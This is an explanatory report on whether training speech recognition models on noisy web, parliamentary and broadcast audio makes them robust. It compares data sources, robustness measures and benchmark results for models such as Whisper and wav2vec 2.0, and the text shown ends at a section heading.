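# Whether training on noisy web and broadcast audio makes speech models more robust, and how to test it

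## Speech recognition models, their training audio and the origin of the claim

Automatic speech recognition converts speech into text, for example to caption online videos, take dictation on phones and transcribe meetings and calls. Recognisers used to combine separately built parts, including a model of sounds, a pronunciation dictionary and a model of word order. Most are now single neural networks that learn the whole task from examples, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. Developers now take many of these examples from video platforms, parliaments and broadcasters, and often credit this audio with making their models robust, meaning able to cope with background noise, accents and unfamiliar kinds of recording.

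### Training and scoring a recogniser

A developer trains a recogniser on stretches of audio paired with their transcripts. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure for a system built at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Software turns the audio into a spectrogram, a grid that gives the power of the sound in each frequency band at each moment. From this grid the network computes, for every moment, a probability for each letter, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank". A loss function then calculates a single number for how badly these probabilities fit the transcript, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it) slightly to lower the loss. These steps are repeated through the whole training set, usually several times.

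Nobody has to mark which moment of the audio belongs to which letter. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* that, for the word "cat", the loss adds up the probabilities of every sequence that leaves "cat" once repeated letters are merged and blanks removed. Many newer models instead predict the text piece by piece from the audio and the words so far, but they too learn from pairs of audio and transcript. A model therefore picks up whatever patterns its pairs contain. If all the training speakers read aloud in quiet rooms, the loss doesn't reward coping with the noise of a passing lorry. If the transcripts leave out every "um", the model will tend to omit them too.

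The usual score is the word error rate (WER), which counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divides by the number of words N in the correct transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the minister will answer questions about the budget on Tuesday" and the model returns "minister will answer questions about the budget on a Thursday". The model has deleted the opening "the", inserted "a" and substituted "Thursday" for "Tuesday". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% because the model can insert any number of extra words.

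WER weights all word errors equally, so a stray "a" counts as much as the wrong day of the week. It also counts "10" in place of "ten" as an error unless both texts are first standardised. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's Whisper models, reports that such standardisation cut WER by up to half on several test sets. Scores from papers that standardise their text differently are therefore hard to compare.

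WER also depends on which audio the test contains. A test is in-distribution if its audio comes from the same kind of source as the training audio, and out-of-distribution if it does not, so one test set can be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another. WER can be much higher on out-of-distribution audio. *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training* (Narayanan, Misra and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google model trained on about 34,000 hours of voice searches and dictation. Its WER was 10.5% on voice searches and 54.9% on YouTube videos.

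The distinction may also explain why models trained on LibriSpeech beat people on its test set but made far more errors than people on other recordings. On LibriSpeech test-clean, a set of audiobook recordings, an often-cited estimate of human error is 5.8%, and the best model had reached 1.4% by 2021. Radford and colleagues suspect that the human transcribers had little or no practice with that kind of audio, while the models had trained on a great deal of it. If so, the comparison is between an in-distribution score for the models and a human score that is closer to an out-of-distribution result.

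### Where the training audio comes from

Speech recognition models have traditionally been trained on read speech, and LibriSpeech is the standard example. OpenSLR, which hosts the corpus, describes it as about 1,000 hours of English books read aloud by LibriVox volunteers. About 960 of those hours are for training. The corpus's makers matched each stretch of audio to its words in Project Gutenberg texts, which OpenSLR also hosts. Because the readers had the text in front of them, the transcripts are close to exact.

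Video platforms offer far more audio. For *YODAS*, Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) extracted keywords from Wikipedia in many languages, searched YouTube for videos under a Creative Commons licence, and then looked for more on each video's channel, because the search kept returning the same popular videos. They collected 86,400 hours with subtitles that users had uploaded, 335,845 hours with YouTube's automatic subtitles and 144,174 hours with none. *YODAS v3* (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026), the newest version, adds 1.1 million hours in 147 languages. It favours recent uploads, to avoid including only widely watched videos. User-uploaded subtitles make up 3.7% of it, compared with 20% of the previous version, perhaps because automatic subtitles have become good enough that fewer people write their own.

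A smaller corpus can be checked more carefully. For *GigaSpeech*, Chen, Chai and colleagues (2021) assembled 10,000 hours of English: 3,846 from YouTube, 3,499 from podcasts and 2,655 from audiobooks. They chose videos with captions written by people, but the captions' timestamps were unreliable, so they joined the captions into one text and realigned it with the audio. They then checked each segment with a recogniser and discarded podcast and YouTube segments whose transcripts differed from the audio by more than 4% of words. They found that human transcribers habitually leave out fillers such as "um", small conjunctions and repeated words. Discarding all such segments would have removed much of the spontaneous speech, so for the largest subset the software restored the missing words.

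Parliaments publish long recordings together with official reports. *VoxPopuli* (Wang, Rivière and colleagues, 2021) draws on European Parliament sessions from 2009 to 2020. It contains about 400,000 hours of audio without transcripts in 23 languages, including interpreters' voices, but only 1,800 hours with transcripts. In the source material, some audio was missing, transcripts were incomplete, and timestamps often cut a speech short or ran two speakers together. The team corrected the boundaries with software that tells speakers apart, aligned the text with a recogniser, and dropped any segment in which the recogniser's output and the official text differed by more than 20% of characters.

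National parliaments are another source of audio. *FT Speech* (Kirkedal, Stepanović and Plank, 2020) contains more than 1,800 hours from 434 speakers in the Danish parliament, and *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus* (2022) contains about 140 hours of meetings. The largest collection with transcripts is *EuroSpeech* (Pfisterer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025), with 61,000 hours from 22 national parliaments. The parliaments' official reports are often not word-for-word, and they include speaker names and procedural notes that nobody spoke. Its pipeline therefore cuts the audio into pieces of 3 to 20 seconds, transcribes each piece with a version of Whisper, and slides that rough text along the official report to find the best match.

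Broadcast audio varies most within a single recording, since a news programme may move in minutes from a studio presenter to a reporter in the street and a guest on a poor telephone line. *SpeechStew* (Chan, Park and colleagues, 2021) used a small corpus of English television news, about 50 hours. Existing subtitles can serve as transcripts for broadcast audio, though subtitlers often shorten speech so that viewers can keep up.

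Training on unchecked text found with the audio is called weak supervision. Audio without text, such as most of VoxPopuli, can still be used for self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns from sound alone before a shorter stage of training with transcripts.

### Two meanings of "noisy"

People who call web audio "noisy" may mean that the sound is poor, with background sounds, echo, distortion or several voices at once, or that the transcripts are unreliable. Radford and colleagues use the word in the second sense when they write of the "noisier training data" in earlier weakly supervised corpora. The distinction matters because nobody argues that wrong transcripts make a model robust. In the same paper, they write that variety in audio quality can help, but that variety in transcript quality does not help in the same way.

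Bad training transcripts make speech models less accurate. Some YouTube subtitles, for example, describe laughter or music instead of transcribing the speech. Li and colleagues trained two English models on 100,000 segments each, one with user-uploaded subtitles and one with automatic ones. The first had a character error rate of 14.9% and the second 32.3%, and most of the difference came from words that the second model left out. Many of the transcripts used to train early Whisper models gave the speaker's name, so the models inserted plausible names that were almost always wrong, and OpenAI had to retrain them briefly on transcripts without names.

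Language labels can be wrong too. Whisper's training data appeared to include 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, but most of that speech was in English. Welsh is also the second-largest language in *YODAS v3*, with roughly 25,000 hours, but that figure may be unreliable because the labels come from YouTube's language setting.

More than 92% of the audio in *YODAS v3* preserves frequencies too high for LibriSpeech's 16 kHz recordings, so in that respect it is better audio. It is difficult because of what was recorded, since many clips have background noise and more than one source of sound.

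In parliamentary recordings, members usually speak into a microphone, so the sound may be quite clear, and the transcripts may well be noisier than the audio. Many people speak, and they do not always read from a script. *ESB* (2022), a benchmark that gathers several English test sets, describes the English part of VoxPopuli as political oratory, largely by non-native speakers. Kirkedal and colleagues found more spontaneous speech in the Danish debates than in the older Danish corpora, which consisted mostly of reading and dictation. But Pfisterer and colleagues warn that parliamentary speech is formal, planned and often repetitive, and that it tends towards standard varieties of a language.

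The usual way to clean up transcripts is to keep a segment only if an existing recogniser roughly agrees with the found text. When the two disagree, the text may be wrong, but the recogniser may equally have failed on an unusual accent or a loud room, and the filter removes the segment either way. A strict filter for transcript noise may therefore also remove some of the varied or noisy audio that is supposed to make models robust. For example, EuroSpeech has 3,282 aligned hours of Maltese, which Whisper transcribes badly, and only 144 remain when the permitted difference is 10% of characters.

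### How the claim arose

Before large web corpora existed, developers who wanted a robust model usually added noise to their training audio. Hannun and colleagues thought it impractical to collect transcribed speech in noisy places, so they mixed clean recordings with clips of noise from public video sites. Noise added by software is called simulated noise, while natural noise is already present in a recording when someone collects it. Simulated noise doesn't capture how people change their voices in loud places, so the team also played noise through headphones to speakers while they read.

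Narayanan and colleagues shifted the emphasis to the sources of the audio. They use "domain" for a group of utterances that share some characteristic, such as their application or codec, and they pooled 162,000 hours from six domains, including 117,000 from YouTube. They also trained models of the same design on single domains and tested all the models on conversational telephone speech, which was not in any of the training data. The WER was 31.4% for the search and dictation model, 27.8% for the call-centre model, 24.2% for the YouTube model and 20.9% for the model trained on all six domains. They thought the YouTube model's advantage most likely came from the varied sources in its data, which is an early form of the claim. But the YouTube model had more than three times as many hours as the search and dictation model and over a hundred times as many as the call-centre model, so we can't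 tell from this comparison whether variety or quantity explains its advantage.

SpeechStew applied the same idea to public data. Chan and colleagues mixed seven existing datasets, 5,140 hours in all, covering audiobooks, telephone calls, meetings, talks, television news and two sets of read sentences. They tested the model on CHiME-6, which consists of conversations recorded in people's homes with distant microphones. Without any training on CHiME-6, the 100-million-parameter model had a WER of 57.2%, poor in itself but better than the 66.7% of an equally large model trained only on CHiME-6's roughly 40 hours. Chan and colleagues credited more data and larger networks rather than noisy audio, and remarked that their model had learned mostly from "a larger pool of less noisy data".

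The claim took its present form with Whisper. Radford and colleagues gathered 680,000 hours of audio that came with transcripts on the internet, and the resulting models made far fewer errors outside LibriSpeech than models trained on LibriSpeech. The first version used no data augmentation, which alters training examples at random to make them more varied. The team wrote that they would instead "rely on the diversity contained within such a large dataset". They did not test this choice by training a second model on the same amount of less varied audio. Most of the published results come from a later model, Large V2, which trained for 2.5 times as many passes over the data and did use augmentation, blanking out random stretches of time and frequency in the spectrogram.

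OpenAI has never published the sources of Whisper's audio. The Whisper paper does not name any platform, though people often assume the audio is mainly from YouTube. Outsiders who want to study data of this kind have had to gather their own, as Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) did in *OLMoASR*. The claim that diverse training data made Whisper robust has spread regardless. A survey by Tabrej and colleagues attributes Whisper's "unprecedented robustness" to "massive data diversity" and presents this as a settled finding.

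Whisper's robustness may have causes other than noisy training audio. Its largest models have 1.55 billion parameters, and size alone may account for part of their robustness. So may the number of hours of training audio, regardless of content. Filtering out bad transcripts may account for much of it, and a developer with clean recordings and enough simulated noise might have reached a similar result without any web audio.

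## Stating the claim so that it can be measured

The claim that training on noisy web audio makes speech models robust is too vague to test. It can mean at least four things, each of which needs a different experiment. Researchers also measure robustness in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two models appears better.

### Four versions of the claim

Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of audiobooks and can collect another 1,000 hours from a video platform. The addition claim is that a model trained on all 2,000 hours will be more robust than one trained on the audiobooks alone. This version is the most useful to developers, who rarely have a reason to discard clean recordings. But a gain would be weak evidence about noisy audio in particular, because another 1,000 hours of audiobooks might have helped too.

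The replacement claim removes that ambiguity. The developer swaps 500 hours of audiobooks for 500 hours of video audio and keeps the total at 1,000, so that only the kind of audio changes. Keeping the total fixed is difficult because two models can train for the same number of hours on different amounts of distinct audio. When Ngo and colleagues compared their web audio with a mixture of academic corpora, both models in each pair trained on the same total hours, up to 452,000. The academic mixture contained only 113,000 distinct hours, so in the largest comparison the academic model trained on each recording four times, while the web model trained on each of its recordings once.

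The remaining two versions concern the reason for any gain. The noise claim is that the poor sound itself helps, so a model trained on speech over traffic or music copes better with traffic and music. The variety claim is that the gain comes from the range of speakers, rooms, microphones, topics and speaking styles in web audio, and that a large collection of quiet recordings with the same range would do nearly as well. The two claims overlap, since a thousand kinds of background noise are also a form of variety, but they lead to different decisions. If the noise claim is right, a developer could mix simulated noise into the audiobooks instead of using web audio. If the variety claim is right, that would achieve little, and clear recordings of several hundred members of parliament might be more useful.

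Research on images suggests that some of these versions could be true and others false. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained models on 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC (drawn from Flickr), LAION (drawn from the wider web) or both. A model trained on equal parts of each was less robust than one trained on the better source alone, and robustness changed smoothly as the team varied the proportions. The same held when they used all 30 million pictures. Mixing sources therefore diluted robustness, whereas a simple variety claim predicts that mixing would increase it. Which source was better also depended on the test, and none of the six sources studied was best on every test. Speech may behave differently, but a developer can't assume that a new source of audio will add its strengths to those of the old one.

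### Four measures of robustness

The simplest measure is the average WER on out-of-distribution test sets. For a model f and K such sets:

A(f) = (WER₁(f) + WER₂(f) + … + WER_K(f)) / K

The average WER across test sets is close to what a user would notice. Each set counts equally, but the sets with the highest WER have the most influence on the average. The average also does not account for how good the model was to begin with.

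Degradation is the WER on hard audio minus the WER on clean audio. With the average above as the hard score and a reference set, usually LibriSpeech test-clean, as the clean one:

D(f) = A(f) − WER_ref(f)

The hard audio can also be the clean test recordings with noise added. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) does this, and reports WER on clean speech separately from a normalised measure of degradation. The weakness of the degradation measure is that a model can score better on it by getting worse on clean audio.

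Relative robustness is the difference that a change in training makes. If f′ is the model trained with the change and f is the same model trained without it:

τ(f′) = A(f) − A(f′)

A positive value means that the change reduced errors. The original definition uses accuracy, so its subtraction is reversed. Relative robustness fits the addition and replacement claims best, because both are about the effect of a change. But it requires two models that differ only in that change, and developers rarely publish such pairs.

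The most elaborate measure is effective robustness, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, devised along with relative robustness. They give the example of a model with 80% accuracy on a standard test and 75% on a harder one, and a second model with 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the harder test, but it has lost 14 points where the first lost only 5. A model that does well on the standard test will usually do well on the harder one too, so they asked how much better a model does than its standard score would lead one to expect. In terms of WER:

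ρ(f) = β(WER_ref(f)) − A(f)

Here β is the expected WER, predicted by a line fitted to ordinary models. Taori and colleagues took 78 image classifiers trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with no special method for robustness. They transformed each model's accuracy on the standard test and on the harder one with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), then plotted the harder-test values against the standard-test values and fitted a straight line. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is much longer than a step from 70% to 71%. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and one that makes fewer errors than the line predicts has a positive value. For speech, 1 − WER can replace accuracy as long as no WER reaches 100%, where the logit is undefined.

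On four natural test sets, the line explained between 83% and almost 100% of the variation among ordinary classifiers. Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, almost none of the methods meant to produce robustness raised models above it. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this didn't work reliably, and one model trained on 300 million pictures fell slightly below the line. Robustness to artificially corrupted pictures was only weakly related to robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard test (a correlation of 0.24), so simulated noise alone may not be enough to test the noise claim.

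Effective robustness can mislead on its own. Some of the classifiers in the study had been trained to withstand images designed to fool them. On video frames, they were on average 6.7 points above the line, but 8.5 points less accurate than the same kind of model without that training. They were above the line only because their standard accuracy had fallen so far. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful method should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

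The advantage of effective robustness is that it seems to depend more on the kind of training data than on the amount. When the team trained classifiers on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the same line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) treats this as a general property of effective robustness on such tests. If it held for speech, the measure could help show whether a gain came from more varied audio or from more audio. But the evidence comes from images, and the smaller training sets were random samples of one dataset.

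### Whisper against wav2vec 2.0

The best-known figures for the claim come from comparing Whisper large-v2 with wav2vec 2.0 large, a Facebook model that was pre-trained with self-supervision and then trained on LibriSpeech. Radford and colleagues chose wav2vec 2.0 because both models have a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech test-clean. On 13 other test sets, Whisper's average WER is 12.8%, a degradation of 10.1 points, and wav2vec 2.0's is 29.3%, a degradation of 26.6 points.

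Radford and colleagues summarise this as 55.2% fewer errors. Calculating the reduction from the two averages gives 56.3%. The published figure is the mean of 13 reductions, one for each test set, which range from 16.1% to 74.7%. Using the averages gives more weight to sets on which both models make many errors. Two sets of recorded conversation, CHiME-6 and the distant-microphone version of the AMI meetings, account for over a third of each model's average. The difference is small here, but two papers that summarise their results in different ways could differ by much more.

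The choice of test sets matters more. One of the 13 is LibriSpeech test-other, which contains harder audiobook recordings from the same collection as the reference set, so it is hardly out-of-distribution for a model trained on LibriSpeech. It also has the smallest reduction, 16.1%, and without it the mean reduction rises to 58.5%.

The gap of 16.5 points between the averages is not a relative robustness, because wav2vec 2.0 is not Whisper without the web audio. The two differ in size, design and hours of transcribed speech as well. Effective robustness does not need a matched pair, and the Whisper paper contains enough figures to work it out. It lists the WER of 14 other models on every test set. Two of them trained on mixtures of datasets and one had more varied pre-training, which leaves 11 ordinary LibriSpeech models. A line fitted to their scores is:

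logit(1 − β) = 0.64 × logit(1 − WER_ref) − 1.54

For a WER of 2.7% on the reference set, the logit of 0.973 is 3.58, and the right-hand side comes to about 0.75. This converts back to an accuracy of 68%, or an expected WER of 32.0%. Whisper's average WER is 12.8%, so its effective robustness is 32.0 − 12.8 = 19.2 points. The same calculation gives 2.7 points for wav2vec 2.0 large.

The table adds two more models from the same paper. Whisper tiny has only 39 million parameters. The self-trained wav2vec 2.0 was pre-trained on about 60,000 hours of audiobooks.

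| Model | WER on LibriSpeech test-clean | Average WER on 13 other sets | Degradation | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 2.7% | 12.8% | 10.1 points | 19.2 points |
| Whisper tiny | 7.6% | 25.4% | 17.8 points | 23.2 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.7% | 29.3% | 26.6 points | 2.7 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 1.8% | 23.0% | 21.2 points | 3.5 points |

The measures rank the models differently. The self-trained wav2vec 2.0 has a lower average WER than Whisper tiny, but Whisper tiny degrades less, only because its score on clean audio is much worse to begin with. Whisper tiny also has the highest effective robustness in the table, ahead of a model that makes half as many errors. Its reference WER of 7.6% is higher than that of the worst of the 11 ordinary models (6.0%), so the line is less reliable there. But the English-only version of Whisper tiny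 has a reference WER of 5.6%, which is within the range, and its effective robustness of 22.1 points is still higher than large-v2's. Average WER is the measure to use when choosing a recogniser, while the others help explain why one model does better than another.

Across Whisper's five sizes, effective robustness stays between 19 and 23 points while the average WER halves, roughly as expected if scale moved models along a line and the training data determined which line they were on. But the line used to measure effective robustness explains only 57% of the variation among the 11 models, far less than in the image study, and one model's average WER is 13 points worse than predicted. None of the 11 beats the line by more than about 4 points, so Whisper's advantage of at least 19 points is well outside the scatter, but an advantage of 3 or 4 points for a new model would mean very little without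 a statistical test.

### A reference set that favours one side

Effective robustness has a deeper problem when the models were trained on different data. LibriSpeech test-clean is in-distribution for wav2vec 2.0 and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, out-of-distribution for Whisper. A model trained on audiobooks has an advantage on test-clean, so its score there overstates its general ability. The line is fitted to models with this advantage, so it pairs good reference scores with poor scores elsewhere. Whisper apparently lacks the advantage, so its 2.7% probably reflects a more capable model than wav2vec 2.0's 2.7%, and part of its 19 points may come from that mismatch.

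*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that robustness comparisons can favor image models that were not trained on the reference data. Models trained on YFCC seemed more robust than models trained on ImageNet when ImageNet was the reference set, but this mostly reversed when the reference set was drawn from YFCC.

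Something similar happens with the speech models if TED talks replace audiobooks as the reference. Whisper tiny has a WER of 7.0% on the TED-LIUM test set, and the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 has 7.4%. On the 11 test sets left after also excluding both LibriSpeech sets, Whisper tiny averages 27.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averages 26.2%. Whisper tiny's lead of about 20 points in effective robustness disappears, and wav2vec 2.0 is slightly ahead. The choice of reference set can therefore change the result substantially. However, this is only one pair of models of very different sizes, and it doesn't settle anything about large-v2, whose WER of 4.0% on TED-LIUM is well below that of any ordinary LibriSpeech model.

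The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose is to use a reference set for each kind of training data. With two, the line becomes a plane:

logit(expected accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on reference set 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on reference set 2) + b

Effective robustness is then the model's actual accuracy on the harder test minus this expected accuracy. In a comparison with ImageNet models, models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only reference set, and 0.00 points with both reference sets. For models trained on YFCC, the figure fell from 2.59 to 0.77. On one of the hardest tests, artistic renditions of objects, accuracy on one reference set explained 22% of the variation between models, and accuracy on two explained 98%. The apparent robustness of the web-trained models came almost entirely from using a single reference set. They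 could still be more accurate on the harder tests, but only by about as much as their accuracy on both kinds of ordinary picture would predict.

Nobody outside OpenAI can apply this remedy to Whisper, because it requires knowing what every model trained on. It could be applied to Ngo and colleagues' models, whose training recordings are publicly listed. A tester would set aside some of the web audio before training, have people transcribe it carefully, and use it as a second reference set alongside LibriSpeech. Shi and colleagues fitted each plane for the web-trained image models to more than 100 models, about half of them trained on mixtures of two sources in different proportions, and training that many speech models would be expensive. Shi and colleagues also assume that the two reference sets resemble each other more than either resembles the harder tests, which may not be true of audiobooks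 and video soundtracks.

### Whether clean and noisy scores still move together

Fitting a line makes sense only if models that do better on familiar audio also tend to do better on unfamiliar audio. Earlier work on images suggested that noise could break this link. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, tested the link on speech commands, which are one-second clips of single words such as "yes", "no" and the digits. The models choose one word from a fixed list, so the score is accuracy, not WER.

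They built 40 models of five designs, from 20,000 to 37 million parameters, and trained them on five versions of the same 25 hours of speech. One version was clean, and another had stretches of time and frequency masked out. The other three had noise mixed in, at levels from slightly louder than the speech to barely audible. One of these used vehicle noises, one used explosions and gunshots, and one used both. The tests used clean clips, clips with noise from the training recordings, clips with new noise, and words from two other speech collections.

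Models that were more accurate on clean speech also tended to be more accurate on noisy speech. For models trained on clean speech, clean accuracy explained 71% of the variation in accuracy on noisy clips. The relation was strongest among the 30 best models and weaker among the poor ones. For models trained on noisy speech, clean accuracy explained more than 87% of the variation, but the test used the same noise recordings as the training data, so it was closer to an in-distribution test. Speech from other collections is a closer match to the claim about web audio. Baranger and Maison found a weaker relation there, perhaps because those tests shared only a few words with the training set. Model size predicted accuracy poorly, and some small models were more accurate than much larger ones, even in noise.

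Their own measures of robustness, F and R, are another example of two reasonable definitions that can disagree. Both compare training with noise to training on clean speech, averaged over the 40 models. F adds the change in accuracy on the clean test to the change on the harder test. R divides the old gap between the two accuracies by the new gap and subtracts one. On words from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, training with vehicle noise gave an F of −0.06 and an R of 30.41, so it did harm by F and helped greatly by R. R has the same weakness as degradation, and it is also unstable, because a single model whose two accuracies nearly coincide can push the average up without limit.

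On Common Voice, which tested the models on unfamiliar speakers, the best model trained on clean speech got 2.8% of the words wrong, and the best one trained on noisy speech got 5.4% wrong. On clips with noise from MUSAN, a public collection of sounds that none of the models had trained on, noisy training cut the lowest error rate from 12.5% to 6.1%. Replacing the spectrograms with features from HuBERT, a network with self-supervised pre-training, while keeping the noisy training removed the loss on unfamiliar speakers and brought the best Common Voice error rate down to 2.0%.

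## What comparisons of finished models can and cannot show

People who argue that web audio makes speech models more robust usually compare existing models, noting for example that Whisper makes fewer errors in noise than models trained on audiobooks. These comparisons require no new training and can include models far larger than most researchers could afford to build. They are good evidence about which models cope with which conditions, but much weaker evidence about why.

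### Whisper in added noise

Radford and colleagues added noise to LibriSpeech test recordings and measured the WER of their best model and 14 others. They used white noise, a steady hiss, and pub noise, which contains indistinct chatter. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measured in decibels, compares the power of the speech with that of the noise. At 40 dB the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise, at 10 dB it has ten times, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

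At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 40 dB, many of the 14 other models made fewer errors than Whisper, and two NVIDIA models trained on a mixture of datasets did best. All 14 got worse quickly as the noise grew louder. With pub noise, Whisper made fewer errors than any of them once the SNR fell below 10 dB.

The ranking in light noise means little, because the 14 models compared with Whisper had all trained at least partly on LibriSpeech, which gave them an advantage in this test. That makes Whisper's lead in heavy noise more impressive. But the test speech was audiobooks with simulated noise added, so the result is not evidence of robustness to accents or spontaneous conversation. The Whisper model was also about five times the size of wav2vec 2.0 large, so its size could explain the lead as well as its training data could.

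### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* covers far more conditions, with 114 scenarios that include environmental noise, echo, changes of pitch, synthetic voices and dinner parties. Most are clean recordings altered by software, but the accented speech, meetings and dinner parties are real recordings.

For each scenario, the benchmark's makers take the rise in WER over clean speech and divide it by an estimate of the scenario's difficulty:

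normalised degradation = 100 × (WER in the scenario − WER on clean speech) / difficulty

Each scenario's difficulty comes from two programs that predict how listeners would rate the quality of the audio, on a scale that averages 50. The score is the rise in WER as a percentage of that difficulty, so a rise of 10 points scores 50 at a difficulty of 20 but only 12.5 at 80. Dividing by difficulty stops a few very harsh scenarios from dominating the average. It also gives less weight to the worst audio, which may be the audio a particular user cares about most.

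The table gives the average English score for each of seven models, and lower is better. The last column leaves out audio processing (filtering, resampling and volume changes), which is one of the nine categories in the average. Most of the hours for HuBERT XL and the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 are audio without transcripts.

| Model | Parameters | Hours of training audio | Normalised degradation | Without audio processing |
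|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 1,550 million | 680,000 | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 680,000 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| Canary | 1,000 million | 85,000 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 317 million | 60,000 | 33.5 | 33.8 |
| HuBERT XL | 964 million | 60,000 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 680,000 | 33.6 | 26.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 million | 960 | 42.4 | 42.7 |

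A leaderboard of mostly familiar test sets is a poor guide to robustness. Canary, an NVIDIA model, led the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, but came fifth in this robustness comparison. Whisper large-v2 came first, despite ranking tenth on the leaderboard. Canary was much more sensitive than Whisper to echo and to changes of speed and pitch. In Spanish, Canary had a lower WER than Whisper large-v2 on clean speech (3.2% against 5.8%), but its normalised degradation on accented speech was 699.9, against 6.8 for Whisper large-v2.

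The makers also fitted separate lines relating degradation to parameter count and to hours of training audio. Models with more parameters were more robust, while more hours made only a minor difference. Larger models were also more robust within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, but not within HuBERT.

Whisper's models of different sizes all learned from the same 680,000 hours of audio, but large-v2 was trained for longer, with augmentation and two kinds of regularisation (measures against memorising the training data) that the others lacked. One kind skips layers of the network at random, and the other varies how words are broken into pieces. Some of large-v2's lead may come from these changes rather than its size.

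Whisper medium and Whisper base were trained in the same way. Medium has ten times as many parameters and less than half the degradation, 15.4 against 33.6. Base did exceptionally badly on audio processing, scoring 88.8, but the gap remains large without that category. Scale therefore clearly helps when the training set is fixed. Without audio processing, medium and large-v2 differ by only 0.7 points, so there is little sign that scale helps much beyond medium's 769 million parameters.

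### Whisper in reverberant rooms

*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) compares the Whisper sizes on echo alone. Each model transcribed 1,600 LibriSpeech recordings, both in their original form and with room acoustics added by software. Reverberation raised WER by 15.50 points for Whisper tiny, 11.44 for base, 7.44 for small, 5.94 for medium and 2.31 for large-v3, a newer version of the largest model.

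The order agrees with Speech Robust Bench, but the numbers are hard to trust. Whisper small has a WER of 35.88% on the clean recordings, but it scored 5.20% on 1,500 clean recordings in Goswami's earlier corpus, *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026). Its character error rate in the newer benchmark is only 2.05%. If a third of the words were wrong, even one wrong character in each would make about 7% of all characters wrong, so the word scoring is probably faulty.

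The character error rates look more plausible, and they give a different order for the larger models. Reverberation raised them by 3.80 points for tiny, 0.48 for medium and 1.44 for large-v3. These results are reasonable evidence that very small Whisper models lose more accuracy in reverberation, but not that the largest model loses the least.

### How the systems of 2026 fare

Newer benchmarks include commercial systems and conditions that earlier ones left out. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced WildASR, which tests seven systems in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. All the speech comes from real people. Some recordings are unaltered, such as those of children, older adults and people with accents, and others have one of five kinds of simulated damage.

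Averages over the seven systems can mislead. With a simulated distant microphone, the average WER on English read sentences rose from 4.1% to 15.8%. Most of that rise came from one system, Deepgram's Nova 2, which reached 71.0% while the other six stayed between 5.1% and 8.9%. A system can also handle one kind of bad audio well and fail on another. On one kind of simulated telephone line, Nova 2 had a WER of 6.6%, but Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio reached 48.3%.

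Whisper large-v3 did well by this standard. Its WER on English read sentences was 4.2% when the audio was undamaged and at most 8.5% when it was damaged. But on English recordings of children its WER was 21.7%, and the best of the seven systems had 18.2%. When the team had synthetic child voices read the same transcripts, Whisper's WER was 3.7%. The synthetic voices had the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation of real children, so a developer who tested only with them would have wrongly concluded that Whisper handled children's speech well.

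The effect of a given kind of damage also depended on the type of speech. Inserting short bursts of noise between stretches of speech raised the average WER from 4.1% to 6.7% on English read sentences, but from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversations. In Japanese and Korean conversations, the character error rate exceeded 100%, so some systems were inserting a great deal of text that nobody spoke. Human listeners made errors on only 4.7% of a sample of the benchmark, so most of the recordings were still intelligible.

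Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, tested 40 recognisers on about 17 hours of English that their company, Hume AI, keeps private. The recordings contain natural noise, so the test is closer to the claim about web audio than tests with added noise are. The median WER across the 40 systems was 4.84% on speech over music and 20.45% on speech over noise such as crowds, traffic and restaurants. The ten best systems had WERs between 12.46% and 19.51% on noise. The team suggests that music is easier to handle because it is easy to separate from speech, while crowd chatter is itself speech.

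The ranking changed with the condition here too. ElevenLabs' Scribe was best on accents, emotional speech and background sound, and had the lowest average WER, 6.72%. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba, was best on conversation, at 6.45%. The ten best systems had error rates roughly one and a half to two times as high for speakers of second-language varieties, such as Indian and Nigerian English, as for native speakers.

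Three of the four test sets, however, come from public online videos, so they resemble the training data of any model trained on web video. Some models may even have trained on the same clips. The fourth set, conversations that Hume recorded itself, avoids this problem.

### Why published models cannot identify a cause

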